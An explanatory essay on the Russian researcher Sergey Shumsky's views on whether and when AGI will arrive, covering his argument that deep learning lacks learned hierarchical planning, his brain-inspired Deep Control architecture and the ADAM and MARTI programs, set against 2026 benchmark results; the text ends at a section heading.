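# Sergey Shumsky on whether and when human-level machine intelligence will arrive

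## Who Sergey Shumsky is and what he has said about when AGI will arrive

Sergey Aleksandrovich Shumsky is a Russian physicist and machine-learning researcher. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to compete with people across all kinds of mental task, needs an architecture modelled on the brain. He has argued this in talks, papers and books since at least 2018, and with colleagues he has built small working programs meant to show how such a machine could learn. Researchers disagree about whether, how and when AGI will arrive. Shumsky has said a good deal about how, but much less about when than the titles of his talks might suggest.

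He came to the subject from plasma physics. *Shumsky, Sergei Aleksandrovich*, his entry in Math-Net.Ru, a Russian database of mathematical journals, starts with two papers from 1986 and 1987, written with V. B. Rozanov, on the fast electrons a laser produces in a plasma. He took his candidate's degree, roughly a PhD, in physics and mathematics in 1988. Neural networks appear later in his publications. Another bibliography, *Sergey Shumsky*, lists a 2001 paper on a self-organising semantic network for the internet. In 2003 he and A. S. Nuzhny published on Bayesian regularisation, a way of keeping a fitted function from following the noise in its data. In 2004, well before deep learning became fashionable, they worked with Rozanov and R. V. Stepanov, using neural networks to process numerical experiments on the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, the mixing that begins when a heavy fluid lies on top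 of a lighter one.

In 2018 Shumsky was still publishing from the Lebedev Physical Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. By 2022 he was at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), in its laboratory for cognitive architectures, which are fixed arrangements of memory, perception, planning and action modules within which a system learns. His latest paper, *MARTI-5* (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2025), lists his affiliation as the company Symbolic Mind Inc. He and Igor Pivovarov, of MIPT, did that work in their own time and without funding. His books include *Machine Intelligence* (2019) and *Vospitanie mashin* (*Raising Machines*), which Alpina Non-Fiction released as an audiobook in 2021.

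In *ADAM — модель искусственной психики* ("ADAM, a model of an artificial psyche"), Shumsky (2022) defines artificial intelligence as algorithms that solve mental tasks at a human level or better. He remarks that the list of such tasks keeps growing. In the 1950s it included chess, theorem proving and machine translation, and researchers later added pattern recognition and the modelling of purposeful animal behaviour. He defines weak AI as a system that matches people in only one narrow area, and he put every machine of the time in that class. He also calls AGI "strong AI".

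Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, each of which builds more abstract features from the layer below. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, such as the score in a game. A large language model is a large neural network trained to predict text, and often trained further to follow instructions and act as an agent.

### The record from 2018 to 2025

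Shumsky's earliest statement is a one-page abstract, *Состояние и перспективы исследований по искусственному интеллекту* ("The state and prospects of research on artificial intelligence"), for the 45th Zvenigorod conference on plasma physics and controlled fusion, held on 2–6 April 2018. In it, Shumsky (2018) announced a real breakthrough. He said machines had practically solved speech recognition, computer vision and machine translation, which had resisted researchers for decades, and that the quality was comparable with people's and still improving. He then asked what had caused this sudden success, what prospects the field had, and how far off "strong" AI was.

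He answered the first question by saying that graphics processors had become powerful enough to train networks with hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters. Such networks form their own hierarchies of abstraction, so essentially the same designs and training algorithms now worked for images, speech and text. He concluded that programmers now had to supply only the ability to learn, which he thought far easier than writing down the laws of thought and expert knowledge in a formal language, as people had long believed they could. The algorithms of sensory intelligence alone had turned out to contain, in some cases, billions of parameters, which nobody could write by hand. Although he does not say so, this removes one old reason for thinking strong AI hopelessly remote.

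Shumsky did not estimate how many years away strong AI was. He wrote that the systems of the day each modeled a single subsystem of the brain, whether sensory, associative or motivational, and that strong AI "will require an understanding of the brain's work at the system level". Nobody yet knew how the brain's main subsystems learn or how they interact. He thought that plenty of data already existed and that researchers needed to look at it from this point of view. This is the closest he came to judging how far off strong AI was, since it suggests that researchers needed to interpret existing data more than take new measurements, though interpretation could also take a long time.

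Later that month, on 23 April, he gave a seminar entitled *Открытые вопросы искусственного интеллекта* (2018), or "Open questions of artificial intelligence". The public listing links to a YouTube recording but has no abstract or transcript, so it doesn't show whether he made a forecast.

His next talk, Shumsky (2019), *Символьное мышление роботов* ("The Symbolic Mind of Robots"), was for OpenTalks.AI, a Russian AI conference, and its slides are dated 14 February 2019. A section headed "Prospects" discusses a robot operating system. It sets sensory, strategic and robotic intelligence side by side, with goal-setting, planning and carrying out the plan beneath them, but gives no year for any of this. Shumsky also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who described his laboratory's research as an attempt to build out from perception to high-level and symbolic thinking. Shumsky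 therefore had the same goal as the best-known deep-learning laboratory of the day but proposed a different way to reach it. His own programme was at an early stage, and the slides end with a toy problem about a car on a mountain and an invitation to the audience to join.

The publisher advertises *Vospitanie mashin* as a book about how our lives will change "in the coming decades". That phrase is the publisher's, and it refers to the social and economic effects of machine intelligence without giving a date for AGI. The same blurb attributes one position to Shumsky, which bears on whether AGI would be welcome but not on when it will come. He is said to believe that the world needs a practical programme for forming a human-like artificial psyche, and a new science of machine education. The stated reason is that individuals, and humanity as a whole, could lose control over their own fate, and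 that a machine close to people in its social instincts and values would be safer. If the publisher reports him correctly, he has a second reason for wanting machines to resemble the brain, separate from whether the resemblance is needed to reach human ability.

Shumsky discusses AGI's prospects most fully in the 2022 ADAM paper, published in the Russian control-theory journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika*. Until recently, he writes, researchers regarded strong AI as a problem of the very distant future and had not even set themselves the practical task of building it. Opinion changed in the few years after the deep learning revolution of the 2010s. He reports that the revolution's leaders now predict a move from unconscious sensory intelligence to machines that plan their own behaviour and "understand" what they are doing and why. For this he cites a 2019 lecture by Yoshua Bengio, a deep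 learning pioneer. He expects such machines to create a mass market for autonomous robots that learn, unlike present robots, which follow programmed behaviour. He sees the main task of the next stage as joining all the kinds of intelligence (he names sensory, motor and strategic) in a single artificial psyche.

Shumsky is describing how other people's expectations changed, and his evidence is thin because he cites only Bengio and no survey of researchers. He clearly shares the newer expectations, since he says his own laboratory aims to build such a psyche. But "the next stage" gives the order of work without specifying how long that stage will take.

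The paper also uses AGI in two senses, which matters to anyone looking for a predicted date. It first describes strong AI as a machine able to compete with people in every area. About a page later, it describes AGI as the joining of all kinds of intelligence in one psyche. Shumsky says his own approach, in which a system learns its skills by reinforcement learning rather than having them programmed in, comes closest to the definition of AGI. This second sense describes how a machine is built rather than how well it performs, so a machine could fit it and still be bad at nearly everything.

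In a plenary report, *Brain-inspired new agi architectures*, Shumsky (2022) called ADAM "a working AGI model". ADAM, the Adaptive Deep Autonomous Machine, was the MIPT laboratory's prototype of Deep Control, his proposed brain-like architecture, and he was then testing it on simple control problems. His description fits only the second sense of AGI, a kind of construction, of which ADAM was a small working example. ADAM could not compete with people in every area, and Shumsky did not claim that it could. *MARTI-4* (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2022) more modestly calls Deep Control "a good candidate for AGI", on the ground that its planning horizon, meaning how far ahead in time it plans, grows as it collects data and adds levels.

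All three 2022 texts came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and made large language models the centre of public argument about AGI. *ADAM* (Shumsky and Baskov, 2023) presented Shumsky's system at the AGI conference in Stockholm in June 2023. Its subtitle includes the word "prototype" but gives no delivery date.

The *MARTI-5* paper of December 2025 mentions language models in a discussion of self-awareness. Pivovarov and Shumsky call claims that today's language or vision models are self-aware "largely speculative", because no deep network contains an identifiable mechanism for telling itself apart from the world. They write that networks already have credible analogues of sensory and cognitive experience, and of agentive experience when a reinforcement-learning loop surrounds them. They nowhere make self-awareness a condition of AGI, and a machine could compete with people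 at every mental task without it, so their judgment doesn't imply that language models cannot become AGI. They plan to try the same principles in richer environments and in machines with bodies, but give no timetable.

### A condition in place of a date

Shumsky's record from 2018 to 2025 thus contains no year, range of years or probability for AGI. It also has no earlier forecast to compare with a later one. He offers instead the 2018 sentence about understanding the brain, which is a different type of forecast from those that make headlines.

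Hassabis, whom Shumsky quoted in 2019, has since given a good example of the headline type of forecast. According to Astana Hub, he told Axios in May 2026 that he still expected AGI by about 2030 and now thought 2029 was possible. In July he wrote that it was probably only a few years away, and he defined it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. These statements give a date and a definition, so a reader in 2031 will be able to judge whether they were right, though there will be some dispute over the definition.

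Shumsky's claim concerns the order of two events. Write A for the year in which AGI arrives and B for the year in which researchers come to understand the brain at the system level. He holds that A cannot be earlier than B. For any year t it follows that

P(A ≤ t) ≤ P(B ≤ t),

or in words, that AGI by a given year is no more likely than the understanding of the brain by that year. Suppose someone puts the chance of that understanding by 2035 at 20 per cent. If Shumsky is right, that person must put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20 per cent or less. Without some such estimate from neuroscience the inequality yields no date at all, and he has not published one. It also caps the probability from one side only. He wrote that strong AI will require the understanding, which leaves open that the understanding might arrive next year and the engineering take another fifty.

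Different events would refute the two types of forecast. If AGI has not arrived by 2031, Hassabis will have been wrong, but no delay, however long, can refute Shumsky's claim. His claim would be refuted if engineers who do not understand the brain in the required sense built a machine that competes with people in every area. This is a real possibility, since DeepMind and others have been trying to reach AGI through deep learning without first waiting for neuroscience.

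Shumsky's 2018 condition depends on what it means to understand the brain at "the system level", and he names no finding or experiment that would show this had been achieved. By 2022 he described his own project as the reverse engineering of the brain's architecture, and said that Deep Control solves the problem of intelligent behaviour over a long planning horizon. One could take this to mean that he thought the condition was on its way to being met and the date had moved closer. He does not draw that conclusion in print, and it should not be attributed to him. The vagueness of the condition could also make his claim hard to refute. If deep learning alone produced a general machine, a defender could always reply that its builders had stumbled on the brain's design without knowing it. To rule out that reply, Shumsky would have to say in advance which features of the brain a machine must have.

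## What Shumsky thinks deep learning lacks

Shumsky sees value in neural networks and does not think engineers should go back to writing rules. In his 2018 abstract, he wrote that the main advantage of deep networks is that they build their own hierarchies of abstract features, so a network with more layers can solve harder problems. He also wrote that machine learning was becoming a synonym for machine intelligence. In the 2022 ADAM paper, he added that AI based on learning had replaced AI based on human knowledge, and that it solved practically every problem in the field with a single method, much better than before.

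His objection is that deep learning has done this for perception and has not yet done it for planning.

### The planning argument

Shumsky starts from the "standard model of the mind", a summary by Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom (2017) of what existing cognitive architectures have in common. In this model, all behaviour consists of cognitive acts, each lasting some tenths of a second. In each act, the mind chooses one rule from its memory of procedures and carries it out. Shumsky accepts this model but thinks it leaves out how a mind strings these acts into the very long, meaningful chains people need to plan over minutes, days, months or years. He calls getting from single cognitive acts to long-term planning the main problem of machine thinking.

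Shumsky holds, almost by definition, that intelligence requires a long horizon. He and Baskov begin their 2023 paper by characterising intelligent agents primarily by far-sighted, purposeful behaviour. This is too strong for intelligence in general, since recognising a face or translating a sentence needs little foresight, and Shumsky counts both as intelligent tasks. It is much more plausible for AGI, because a machine that competes with people at everything must also compete at long projects such as building a house or running a laboratory.

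The difficulty with long horizons is combinatorial. If an agent has c options at each step and plans L steps ahead, the number of possible chains of actions is

C = c^L,

and Shumsky takes C as the measure of how hard it is to find the best strategy. To see how fast it grows, suppose that a person performs three cognitive acts a second and has only two options each time. One minute then contains 180 acts and 2^180 possible chains, or about 10^54. Shumsky's own upper estimate for the number of cognitive acts in a whole human life is 10^10. So nobody could learn to plan a minute of behaviour by trying out the chains, or by going through them in the head.

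People manage, he argues, because they plan hierarchically. They choose a rough plan first and work out the details of a stage only when they reach it, and at every level they choose among relatively few options. An invented example gives an idea of the saving. Take a task of 12 steps with 10 options at each step. A planner that compares complete chains has 10^12 of them to consider. Now divide the task into 3 stages of 4 steps, with 10 possible aims for each stage. The planner compares 10^3 rough plans, picks one, and then looks for the best 4 steps within each stage, which makes

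10^3 + 3 × 10^4 = 31,000

comparisons, about 32 million times fewer. If it leaves the later stages until it gets to them, it needs only 11,000 comparisons before its first move.

More levels save more. Let every plan at every level have k parts, and let there be d levels, so that L = k^d. There is one plan at the top, k plans on the next level down, then k^2, and so on, and each costs c^k comparisons. The total is

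c^k (1 + k + … + k^(d−1)) = c^k (L − 1)/(k − 1),

which grows in proportion to L, where the number of complete chains grows exponentially. With 10 options, 4 parts and 3 levels, a plan of 64 steps costs 210,000 comparisons instead of 10^64. This makes it easier to understand why Shumsky and Baskov describe their own system as having a "potentially unlimited planning horizon".

But the arithmetic holds only if the planner already knows which stages are useful and can solve each one separately, so that a good solution to the first stage does not spoil the second. Someone crossing a river can divide the journey at the bridge only if they know the bridge exists. Finding good stages is itself a search problem, and the figure of 31,000 does not include that search.

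Shumsky thinks deep learning falls short because the hierarchies it learns are of features rather than plans. Traditional cognitive architectures could include hierarchies of plans, but their designers had to write them by hand. Shumsky relies on Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that all existing methods of hierarchical planning depended on hierarchies of abstract and concrete actions that people had generated. Russell added that researchers did not yet understand how a machine could learn such hierarchies.

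Shumsky slightly overstates his case when he writes that hierarchical planning is still absent from deep learning. Researchers had worked on the problem for years, and he knew their work, since he and Baskov cite a 2004 paper by Bakker, Schmidhuber and others on discovering subgoals and a 2017 paper by Vezhnevets and colleagues on "feudal networks", in which one part of a network learns to set goals for another. It would be safer to say that the most famous successes of deep reinforcement learning did not use a learned hierarchy of plans.

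### The AlphaZero example

Shumsky's example is a deep learning success, AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. He credits its neural network with stunning intuition, because it can evaluate any position and pick out the best moves. But the network proposes moves only one step ahead, so at every turn AlphaZero has to choose among them by calculating a very large tree of variations, tens of moves deep. He concludes that the program plays superbly but needs a huge amount of computation, because the number of combinations explodes. His 2019 slides summarize this as deep intuition "Yes", deep planning "No".

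The slides also give the amount of computation AlphaZero used, in teraflops-years. One teraflops-year is a trillion arithmetic operations a second for a year, or about 3 × 10^19 operations. Shumsky gives roughly 3 teraflops-years for updating the network's weights and 500 for searching through options, so the search took more than 150 times as much computation as the updates. He lists both under the complexity of learning, which suggests that the 500 covers the search AlphaZero did while it played its training games. He does not show how he arrived at either number.

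The example supports the claim that searching without hierarchical plans takes a lot of computation. It does not show that a machine without such plans must play badly, since AlphaZero plays better than any person. Shumsky calls the search "brute force", which is misleading because the network steers it toward promising moves and away from most of the legal ones. His case is stronger outside board games. AlphaZero can look ahead because it has the exact rules of chess, but a robot in a kitchen has no such rules to work from. Even if it could search thirty steps deep, at three cognitive acts a second it would see only ten seconds ahead.

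### His silence on language models

No published statement has come to light in which Shumsky extends his argument about planning to language models. One might expect him to, since a language model produces text one small piece at a time, much as AlphaZero's network proposes one move at a time. The abstract of his paper with Baskov, which appeared about half a year after ChatGPT, does not mention language models, and none of the paper's 24 references is to a paper about them. His 2025 remarks with Pivovarov concern self-awareness, not planning. On the record, then, his argument about planning is about deep learning as it stood between 2018 and 2022, and applying it to the models of 2026 goes beyond what he is known to have said.

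Shumsky's colleagues in Russia were discussing the matter. Anton Kolonin, an AI developer at the SingularityNET project, reported a 2023 poll of the Russian-language AGI community. In it, 3 per cent said that GPT already was AGI, 15 per cent that it almost was, 37 per cent that it was one part of AGI with much more still missing, and 24 per cent that it was a dead end. Kolonin does not mention Shumsky, and the poll does not show how Shumsky would have voted.

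### The argument against the systems of 2026

Nobody designed the leading models of 2026 to copy the brain's planning system, so they are a fair test of whether long tasks require one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

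The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 27-hour figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This range hardly matters for Shumsky's argument, because even 12 hours of human work contains well over 100,000 cognitive acts.

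A long time horizon does not show that a model plans far ahead, however. A model that writes a program can make a change, run the program, read the error message and try again, and it may get through a day's work this way without looking far ahead. A defender of Shumsky could therefore say that METR has measured persistence rather than foresight. But if models finish such tasks by short steps and frequent correction, then long tasks need long plans less often than he supposed. If they finish them by dividing the work into stages, then deep networks have learned the hierarchies of plans that he said they lacked. In either case the formula C = c^L still holds, since it is only arithmetic, but it does not follow that a machine without an architecture built for hierarchical planning will be unable to cope with long tasks.

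One could still reply that the models have borrowed their stages from people. Their training text is full of recipes, project plans and manuals, so in a sense they still rely on human-generated hierarchies, as Russell said all planners did. Results on ARC-AGI-3 make this reply harder to defend. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets reasoning tests for AI, published the benchmark in March 2026. Its games are unfamiliar, abstract and turn-based, and come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, model how the game behaves, and plan. People can solve all of the games.

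In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test setup and 99.9 per cent with a setup adapted to it. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with an adapted setup. No manual for these games existed, though the models could still have learned general habits of problem-solving from human text.

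The cost figures are relevant to what Shumsky says about AlphaZero. With the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort, and the run cost about $48,000. At maximum effort it scored 62.7 per cent, and the run cost only about $26,000 because Astra solved the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls to the model. Both sums are large for puzzles that people solve unaided, so Shumsky's complaint about the price of machine planning still has some force.

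Astra's method is, if anything, encouraging for Shumsky, who argued in 2019 that robots need symbolic thinking and that symbolic thinking is close to planning. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, with the mechanics written as logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its actions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has campaigned for symbolic methods for nearly a decade, felt vindicated by the result. But he also pointed out, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that outsiders know little about how the system works and that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The result counts in favour of symbols in planning, and against the idea that a machine will use them only if its designers reproduce the brain's architecture. It does not show whether the plans must form a hierarchy, because ARC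 Prize does not report whether Astra's plans had levels, with rough plans above detailed ones.

The difference between the two setups also matters. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its context tripled its score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with the two settings enabled. So Shumsky has a point when he insists that a network alone is not enough and that the arrangement of memory around it matters a great deal, though in this case the arrangement consisted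 of two software settings.

Both sets of results come from tasks in which a machine can check whether it is succeeding. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. These failures are a reason to doubt that AGI has arrived, but they are weaker evidence for Shumsky's diagnosis, because poor judgement about what makes an evaluation useful is a different fault from being unable to plan far ahead.

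Robotics is a better place to look for support, and Shumsky has always had robots in mind. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system for long tasks in which an agent must navigate a physical setting. A model that handles images and text works out the initial situation, and a separate symbolic planner then searches for a sequence of actions, using explicit rules about which actions are possible. Models of 4 to 27 billion parameters paired with this planner did substantially better than larger models that chose actions directly from visual input, so explicit planning evidently still helps here. Yet the planner relies on tree search, the sort of method Shumsky criticises in AlphaZero, and its rules are given in advance, whereas he wants the machine to acquire its rules of behaviour from experience.

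Shumsky wants machines that go on learning throughout their lives, but neither METR's tasks nor ARC-AGI-3 tests this. In his 2019 slides he calls for planning and learning "in real time", and in the ADAM paper he wants a system that constantly accumulates experience of different tasks in different contexts. Astra's notes last for only one game. Shumsky also wants robots that learn their behaviour, and a turn-based puzzle that waits for each move reveals little about controlling a body. He argues that a system which constantly compares its predictions with what happens can learn even when no reward arrives, and he counts this as an advantage over ordinary deep reinforcement learning, but he does not claim that it will need only a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence against a general claim that deep networks learn slowly, since Astra worked out most of the new games in fewer actions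 than people did, although it had already had an enormous amount of training.

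## The brain-like architecture he proposes and how it has performed

Deep Control is Shumsky's attempt to supply the plans he thinks deep learning lacks. It is a stack of similar layers, each controlling behaviour on a longer time scale than the one below. He bases this layout on the brain, and the system learns the plans.

### What he copies from the brain

Shumsky models Deep Control on the loop between the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures that help to select actions. In his account, the cortex holds a model of the world, and the basal ganglia record how desirable its various states are. The loop has levels that turn a motivation into a plan and then into movement. Every level has the same set of modules, in different parts of the cortex, the basal ganglia and the midbrain. Dopamine from the midbrain supplies the learning signal.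 He also copies the way the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, given what it is about to do, and learns from its errors.

Shumsky's learning rule has better support than his account of how the cortex stores the sequences that planning depends on. Recordings from animals suggest that dopamine neurons signal the gap between expected and actual reward, which is close to what the rule needs. But he himself calls the cortical modules that are supposed to store sequences "hypothetical", and Pivovarov and Shumsky only conjecture that neighbouring columns of cortex join up to memorise patterns in time.

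Shumsky starts from the "standard model of the mind", which puts working memory at the centre. Perception and a long-term memory for facts feed into it, rules change its contents, and a motor module carries out the result. Shumsky identifies working memory with the current activity of the cortex and places control over it in the basal ganglia. His Deep Control architecture differs mainly in that it has built-in levels of planning and learns what goes into them, whereas the standard model relies on hand-written hierarchies of rules.

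### One layer, step by step

At each tick of the clock the bottom layer receives a vector

x = (r, o, a),

where r is the reward, o the sensor readings and a the signals sent to the motors. It returns a forecast of the next vector. For r and o this is only a prediction, but for a it is the actual command to the motors.

The Coder first turns the vector into symbols. It has several modules, and each sorts past vectors into clusters in its own way and labels a new vector with the cluster it falls into. Seven modules with 30 clusters each give

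30^7 ≈ 2.2 × 10^10

different codes, more than Shumsky's upper estimate of the cognitive acts in a human life. The compression is drastic. His 2019 slides put an image at about a million bits and a symbol at about five, so seven symbols come to some 35 bits. If a full cup and an empty one fall into the same seven clusters, no later module can tell them apart.

The Parser then merges pairs of symbols that often occur one after the other into morphemes, chains that stand for learned pieces of behaviour. It can also merge morphemes into longer ones. If a robot arm often produces A (approach), G (grip) and L (lift) in that order, the Parser first stores AG, then AGL, and from then on treats the whole movement as one unit. The method is byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique from 1994 that language models also use to divide up text.

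Semantic memory counts how often each morpheme follows each other one. It is the layer's model of the world, and it says nothing about what is worth doing. For that the layer keeps a value V(w) for every morpheme w, and when w′ follows w it adjusts the value by a rule called SARSA:

V(w) ← V(w) + α(r + γV(w′) − V(w)).

Here α sets the learning speed and γ discounts future rewards. If α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, the reward r is 1, a morpheme has no value yet (V(w) = 0) and its successor has V(w′) = 0.5, then the bracket is 1 + 0.45 − 0 = 1.45 and the morpheme's new value is 0.145. If the same thing happens again, the bracket shrinks to 1.305 and the value rises to 0.2755. With repetition, the value approaches 1.45, where the bracket is zero and learning stops. The bracket is the gap between expected and actual reward, which dopamine appears to signal.

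The Planner looks up which morphemes can follow the latest one and picks the most valuable. In the 2023 version, Shumsky and Baskov multiply value by probability, so an option worth 2 that follows one time in ten (0.2) ranks below an option worth 1 that follows half the time (0.5). Their Planner also keeps several plans in reserve and drops any that the newest symbol contradicts. In the bottom layer, the Decoder then turns the chosen plan's symbols back into motor signals. In a higher layer, it gives the layer below a ranked list of morphemes that would carry out the plan.

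### How the layers stack

A higher layer receives each morpheme from the layer below as a vector recording how often every other morpheme comes before and after it. Opening a door with the left hand happens in much the same circumstances as opening it with the right, so the two vectors are close together and the Coder above gives them similar symbols. The upper layer can then plan to open the door and leave the choice of hand to the lower one. Shumsky compares this with language, where a word's contexts determine its meaning.

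Shumsky and Baskov limit each layer's planning horizon, T, to about ten steps, which corresponds to γ = (T − 1)/T = 0.9, because longer horizons take far more iterations to learn. Even with the best form of Q-learning, a standard way of learning values, the number of iterations grows with the cube of T, so a horizon of 100 steps takes on the order of a million. Stacking layers extends the overall horizon. If every morpheme held ten symbols, three layers would span 1,000 steps and ten layers would span 10^10, about as many as a human life contains.

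The weak point is how the machine chooses its stages. The Parser merges pairs that occur frequently, but frequent chains aren't necessarily useful. A robot that begins by moving at random will repeat many useless movements. Reward partly corrects this, because the Planner chooses valuable chains more often and the Parser then encounters them more often. But a rare action, such as turning a key in a lock, may decide whether the whole plan succeeds and still never reach the threshold for merging. Shumsky and Baskov say that Deep Control learns the hierarchies that, according to Stuart Russell, nobody yet knew how to learn. Only a test with several working layers could show that the hierarchies it learns are good.

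### ADAM and the 2022 learning curves

ADAM was the first of the programs with reported results. It explores its surroundings to gather data, builds one layer from them, and adds another when it meets a criterion for expansion. Shumsky tested it on two standard exercises. In CartPole, the program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It earns a point for each tick and has to last at least 200 ticks. In MountainCar, the toy problem from his 2019 slides, the program has to drive a car up a slope to a flag in fewer than 200 ticks, and it loses a point for each tick.

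Shumsky plots rewards for up to 10,000 attempts at CartPole and 5,000 at MountainCar, and they rise in both. He calls the results preliminary and gives neither final averages nor scores for any other algorithm. He says MIPT was using the code in an automatic stock-trading system but does not report how well it traded.

Both curves come from an ADAM with a single layer. They are evidence that the modules of one layer can learn together, but they do not test the hierarchy, because a one-layer ADAM has no rough plan above a detailed one.

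### The Atari programs

MARTI-4, which Pivovarov and Shumsky built in 2022, has two layers and plays Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. It reads the console's memory instead of the picture, so it does not have to interpret images. Each first-layer module receives a random part of that memory and predicts its next symbol. Each second-layer module combines the symbols of three first-layer modules with the latest action.

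Their first idea, choosing the move with the highest forecast reward, failed because at almost any moment some module that saw only a fragment of the game forecast a very high reward from a wrong move. They therefore had a model of the basal ganglia count how many modules rated each action positively. They also added a "surprise feeling", an internal reward that the program receives when the forecasts of enough modules suddenly improve. They credit this reward with much faster learning, but report no run without it.

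In short games of 500 steps, MARTI-4 went from losing by about 15 points to losing by about one, after 500 to 700 games and three or four hours on a single ordinary processor. In full-length games, it lost by 15.8 points on average. Both results are possible because a player who has learned to return the ball concedes few points in a short game but still loses a long one.

MARTI-5, their 2025 program, tries to identify which part of its input represents itself. It takes the most active coordinates of the console's memory as candidates and measures how much better it can predict each one given its own last action. The gain, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probability with the action to the probability without it. If it predicts a paddle's next position with probability 0.4 without the action and 0.8 with it, the gain is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, just enough for it to classify the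 paddle as its own. The opponent's paddle shows little or no gain. Some modules then choose a desirable state of the game, and others vote for the action that would move the program's own paddle to where it needs to be.

Pivovarov and Shumsky compare its scores with those of other players, including SARSA, an older program that uses the value rule given above, and DQN, DeepMind's first well-known deep network for Atari games.

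| Player | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | −19 | 5.2 |
| MARTI-4 | −15.8 | no score |
| MARTI-5 | −11.5 | 50 |
| Average human | −3 | 31 |
| DQN | 20 | 168 |

They write that MARTI-5 substantially outperforms the average human on both games, but their figures support this only for Breakout. At Pong, MARTI-5 lost by 11.5 points, while the average human lost by 3. MARTI-5 scored 420 in its best game of Breakout, compared with 225 in DQN's best, but the averages are a better guide.

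It is also hard to say how much the self-model contributed, because MARTI-5 trained for 50,000 games and MARTI-4 for only 500, and the two programs differ in other ways. MARTI-4 was no longer improving noticeably by the end of its 500 games, so more training alone would probably not have let it match MARTI-5. Only testing MARTI-5 with the self-model switched off could show how much the self-model helped.

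Pivovarov and Shumsky point out that MARTI-5 learns continuously, without replaying old games, on one processor in about 100 hours. But it needed a lot of experience, about 170 million steps of play, while by their account DQN learned from some 10 million frames that it used repeatedly. They suggest that longer training would help. MARTI-5's small size may matter too. They estimate that the human cortex has 200 million columns, and the mature MARTI-5 in their diagram has 50 modules representing columns.

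Neither program tests the hierarchy of time scales. In MARTI-4 the first layer builds no chains, so the second layer takes in more of the game at once but does not appear to work on a longer time scale. Its horizon is two or three steps, and its makers call it only a testbed. They left hierarchical planning out of MARTI-5 to study the self-model by itself.

### The 2023 prototype and language

By 2023 Shumsky and Baskov had again tested only the single-layer ADAM on control problems. They were trying out a multilayer version on language, where it is easy to see what each layer has learned: words in the first, phrases in the second and sentences in the third. They promised the results in a separate article, but no such article has been found. Those results would provide the most informative test of Deep Control so far.

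They did compare ADAM with language models in one respect, training time. On a single processor, they write, ADAM learns from about one gigabyte of text an hour, however many layers it has, because each layer passes on a shorter sequence than it receives. At that rate, the 1.2 terabytes they give for GPT-3's training set would take 50 days. The arithmetic is right, but it covers only how fast ADAM processes text, and they report no measure of how well it then predicts or writes text. They also describe no conversation with ADAM, though they expect it to learn conversation easily because it has a value function at its core, whereas ChatGPT's makers added reinforcement learning to a model already trained on text.

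### Whether AGI needs such a design

Deep Control scored poorly at Pong, which does not refute it, but even good scores would not have shown that AGI needs it. If Shumsky is right about the brain, at least one general intelligence runs on layered loops, dopamine and prediction. To conclude that every general intelligence must work this way, he would also need to show that no other arrangement would work. He could not show this from neuroscience, which studies only brains.

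His best argument for necessity, which he makes with Baskov, is that an AGI with an unlimited planning horizon requires hierarchical reinforcement learning because the number of possible plans explodes. Even if they are right, the argument supports hierarchy in general rather than clusters, morphemes or columns in particular, and ordinary neural networks can be hierarchical too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) describes deep networks that researchers had already built in which higher levels update more slowly than lower ones, an arrangement that resembles some findings about the cortex.

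People who want brain-like AGI also disagree about which features of the brain matter. In *Alien Versus Natural-Like Artificial General Intelligences*, Schneider and Bołtuć (2023) require a "natural-like" AGI to have, among other things, predictive coding, lifelong learning, internal navigation maps, and innate knowledge of objects, numbers and other agents. Deep Control has the first two, but Shumsky describes no navigation maps, and his programs start with no knowledge of the world. By this definition his machine would count as alien, along with ChatGPT. So would an AGI modelled on the octopus. Schneider and Bołtuć mention that octopuses may solve problems and use tools with a brain very unlike a mammal's. An octopus is not a general intelligence in the human sense, but it suggests that evolution produced flexible behaviour in more than one way.

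Schneider and Bołtuć have another reason for preferring natural-like machines: an alien one may fail in unexpected ways. Someone can accept this and still think an alien AGI is possible.

### Steering by reward

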